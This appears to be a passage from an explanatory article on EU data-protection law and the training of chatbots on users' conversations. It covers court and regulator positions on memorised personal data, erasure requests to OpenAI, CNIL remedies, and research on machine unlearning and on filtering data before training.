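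Courts have also considered, in copyright cases, whether a model contains the works used to train it. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London found that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. Neither court applied the GDPR, but the Munich reasoning supports the EDPB's approach of asking what people can get out of a model.

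For most chats, a company may be able to show that the risk of extraction is insignificant. This would be harder for a distinctive story that a user pasted into dozens of conversations, especially if the company trained on them several times.

### What follows from unlawful training

Suppose an authority finds that OpenAI unlawfully trained a model on subscribers' health chats. Opinion 28/2024 distinguishes three scenarios:

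- **OpenAI runs a model that still contains personal data.** The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes it unlawful to run the model. This depends partly on whether training and running it have separate purposes.
- **Another company runs that model.** It must first make appropriate checks on how OpenAI obtained the data, including whether an authority or court has found a breach.
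- **OpenAI makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** If running the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach does not make it unlawful.

A company that relies on anonymisation has to prove that its model is anonymous, and the authority can still punish the original training. Critics can fairly object that anonymisation still lets the company keep the commercial benefit of data it had no right to use. The EDPB says that an authority may order a company to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that is impossible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

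US regulators have required companies to delete models. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. Deleting a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use would be far more disruptive, so a European authority would probably order retraining first. No European authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large language model.

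### Erasure and objection after training

In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. They were dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to its Irish counterpart. The Irish authority closed the case in 2025.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI said it doesn't index its training data by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but such a search won't find every passage about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It then promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

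The authority asked the complainant whether this was enough. It received no response, so it treated the case as settled, almost two years after the first request. OpenAI's promises covered only future training and did not change any existing model.

When a model has memorised someone's data, CNIL considers retraining without that data the most effective remedy, and lets a company deal with several requests in one retraining run. Until it retrains, or if retraining would be disproportionate, the company can filter the chatbot's answers. CNIL prefers general filters that block personal data to a blacklist of people who have objected, because a blacklist has to be kept secure and can help an attacker work out who is on it.

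How much a company must do depends on the harm to the person and the cost to the company. CNIL would in principle let a company refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a model that describes their public role accurately. It would require a solution for someone whose insurance settlement appears in a model's answers. A subscriber whose illness appeared in ChatGPT's answers would be in much the same position. If the model has learned from a chat without memorising any personal data, erasure rights don't apply to the weights.

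### The state of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data does this exactly, but it is very expensive.

A company can limit retraining by dividing the training data among separate smaller models and combining their answers. If there are 20 models and a subscriber's chats went to only one, the company has to retrain only that one to erase them. But if 100 subscribers whose chats are spread at random among the models ask for erasure at the same time, the company will have to retrain nearly all 20. Splitting the data also tends to make the combined model worse.

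Other methods adjust the finished model. The simplest reverses ordinary training by running the chat through the model and changing the weights to make the chat's words less likely. This is fast, but it can damage related knowledge and may hide the information without removing it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* by taking models that had apparently unlearned some material and rounding their weights to four bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. In *MUSE*, another test published in 2025, Shi, Lee and colleagues found that unlearning methods also performed poorly when requests were repeated, as they constantly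 would be at a company with millions of users.

Lee and colleagues had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate the suppressed model. The copy learned the visible behaviour without most of the hidden knowledge. It resisted attempts to restore that knowledge about as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing as retraining. That is still a lot of computing to remove one chat at one person's request. They also removed whole areas of knowledge, such as arithmetic, which are easier to test for than a single conversation.

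In January 2026 CNIL called the research promising and warned that companies may have to grant requests tomorrow that they can refuse today.

### Stopping a use or repairing it later

Filtering data before training has worked better than removing knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The models then withstood 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, far more than models given safeguards after training. Leaving out private chats is a different task, but a company that knows which accounts have opted out can exclude their chats without analysing them.

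Past enforcement also suggests that authorities can achieve more before training than after it. Companies have abandoned or changed plans when an authority intervened before training, as in the cases of Meta and the AI agents. Italy's order came after launch, but it worked because it blocked a service that OpenAI wanted to keep running. The Irish authority got the data deleted in its case against X, but apparently nothing was removed from a model.

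Subscribers struggle to act early because they often learn about training only after it has begun. Courts can be strict about delay. In summer 2025, the Dutch foundation SOMI asked a court in Schleswig for an injunction against Meta's AI training, which had already started. The court refused in August because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. An authority that learns of a plan before training starts is much better placed to act, provided the company tells it the truth.

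Remedies after training are still needed, because without them a company that trained quickly and in secret would do better than one that asked first. Chats usually enter at a late stage of training, so companies could make these remedies less expensive by saving a copy of the model just before then. If an authority later found the use of health chats unlawful, the company could return to the saved copy and repeat only the later stages without them. An authority could require a saved copy as a safeguard when it allows training on chats to begin.
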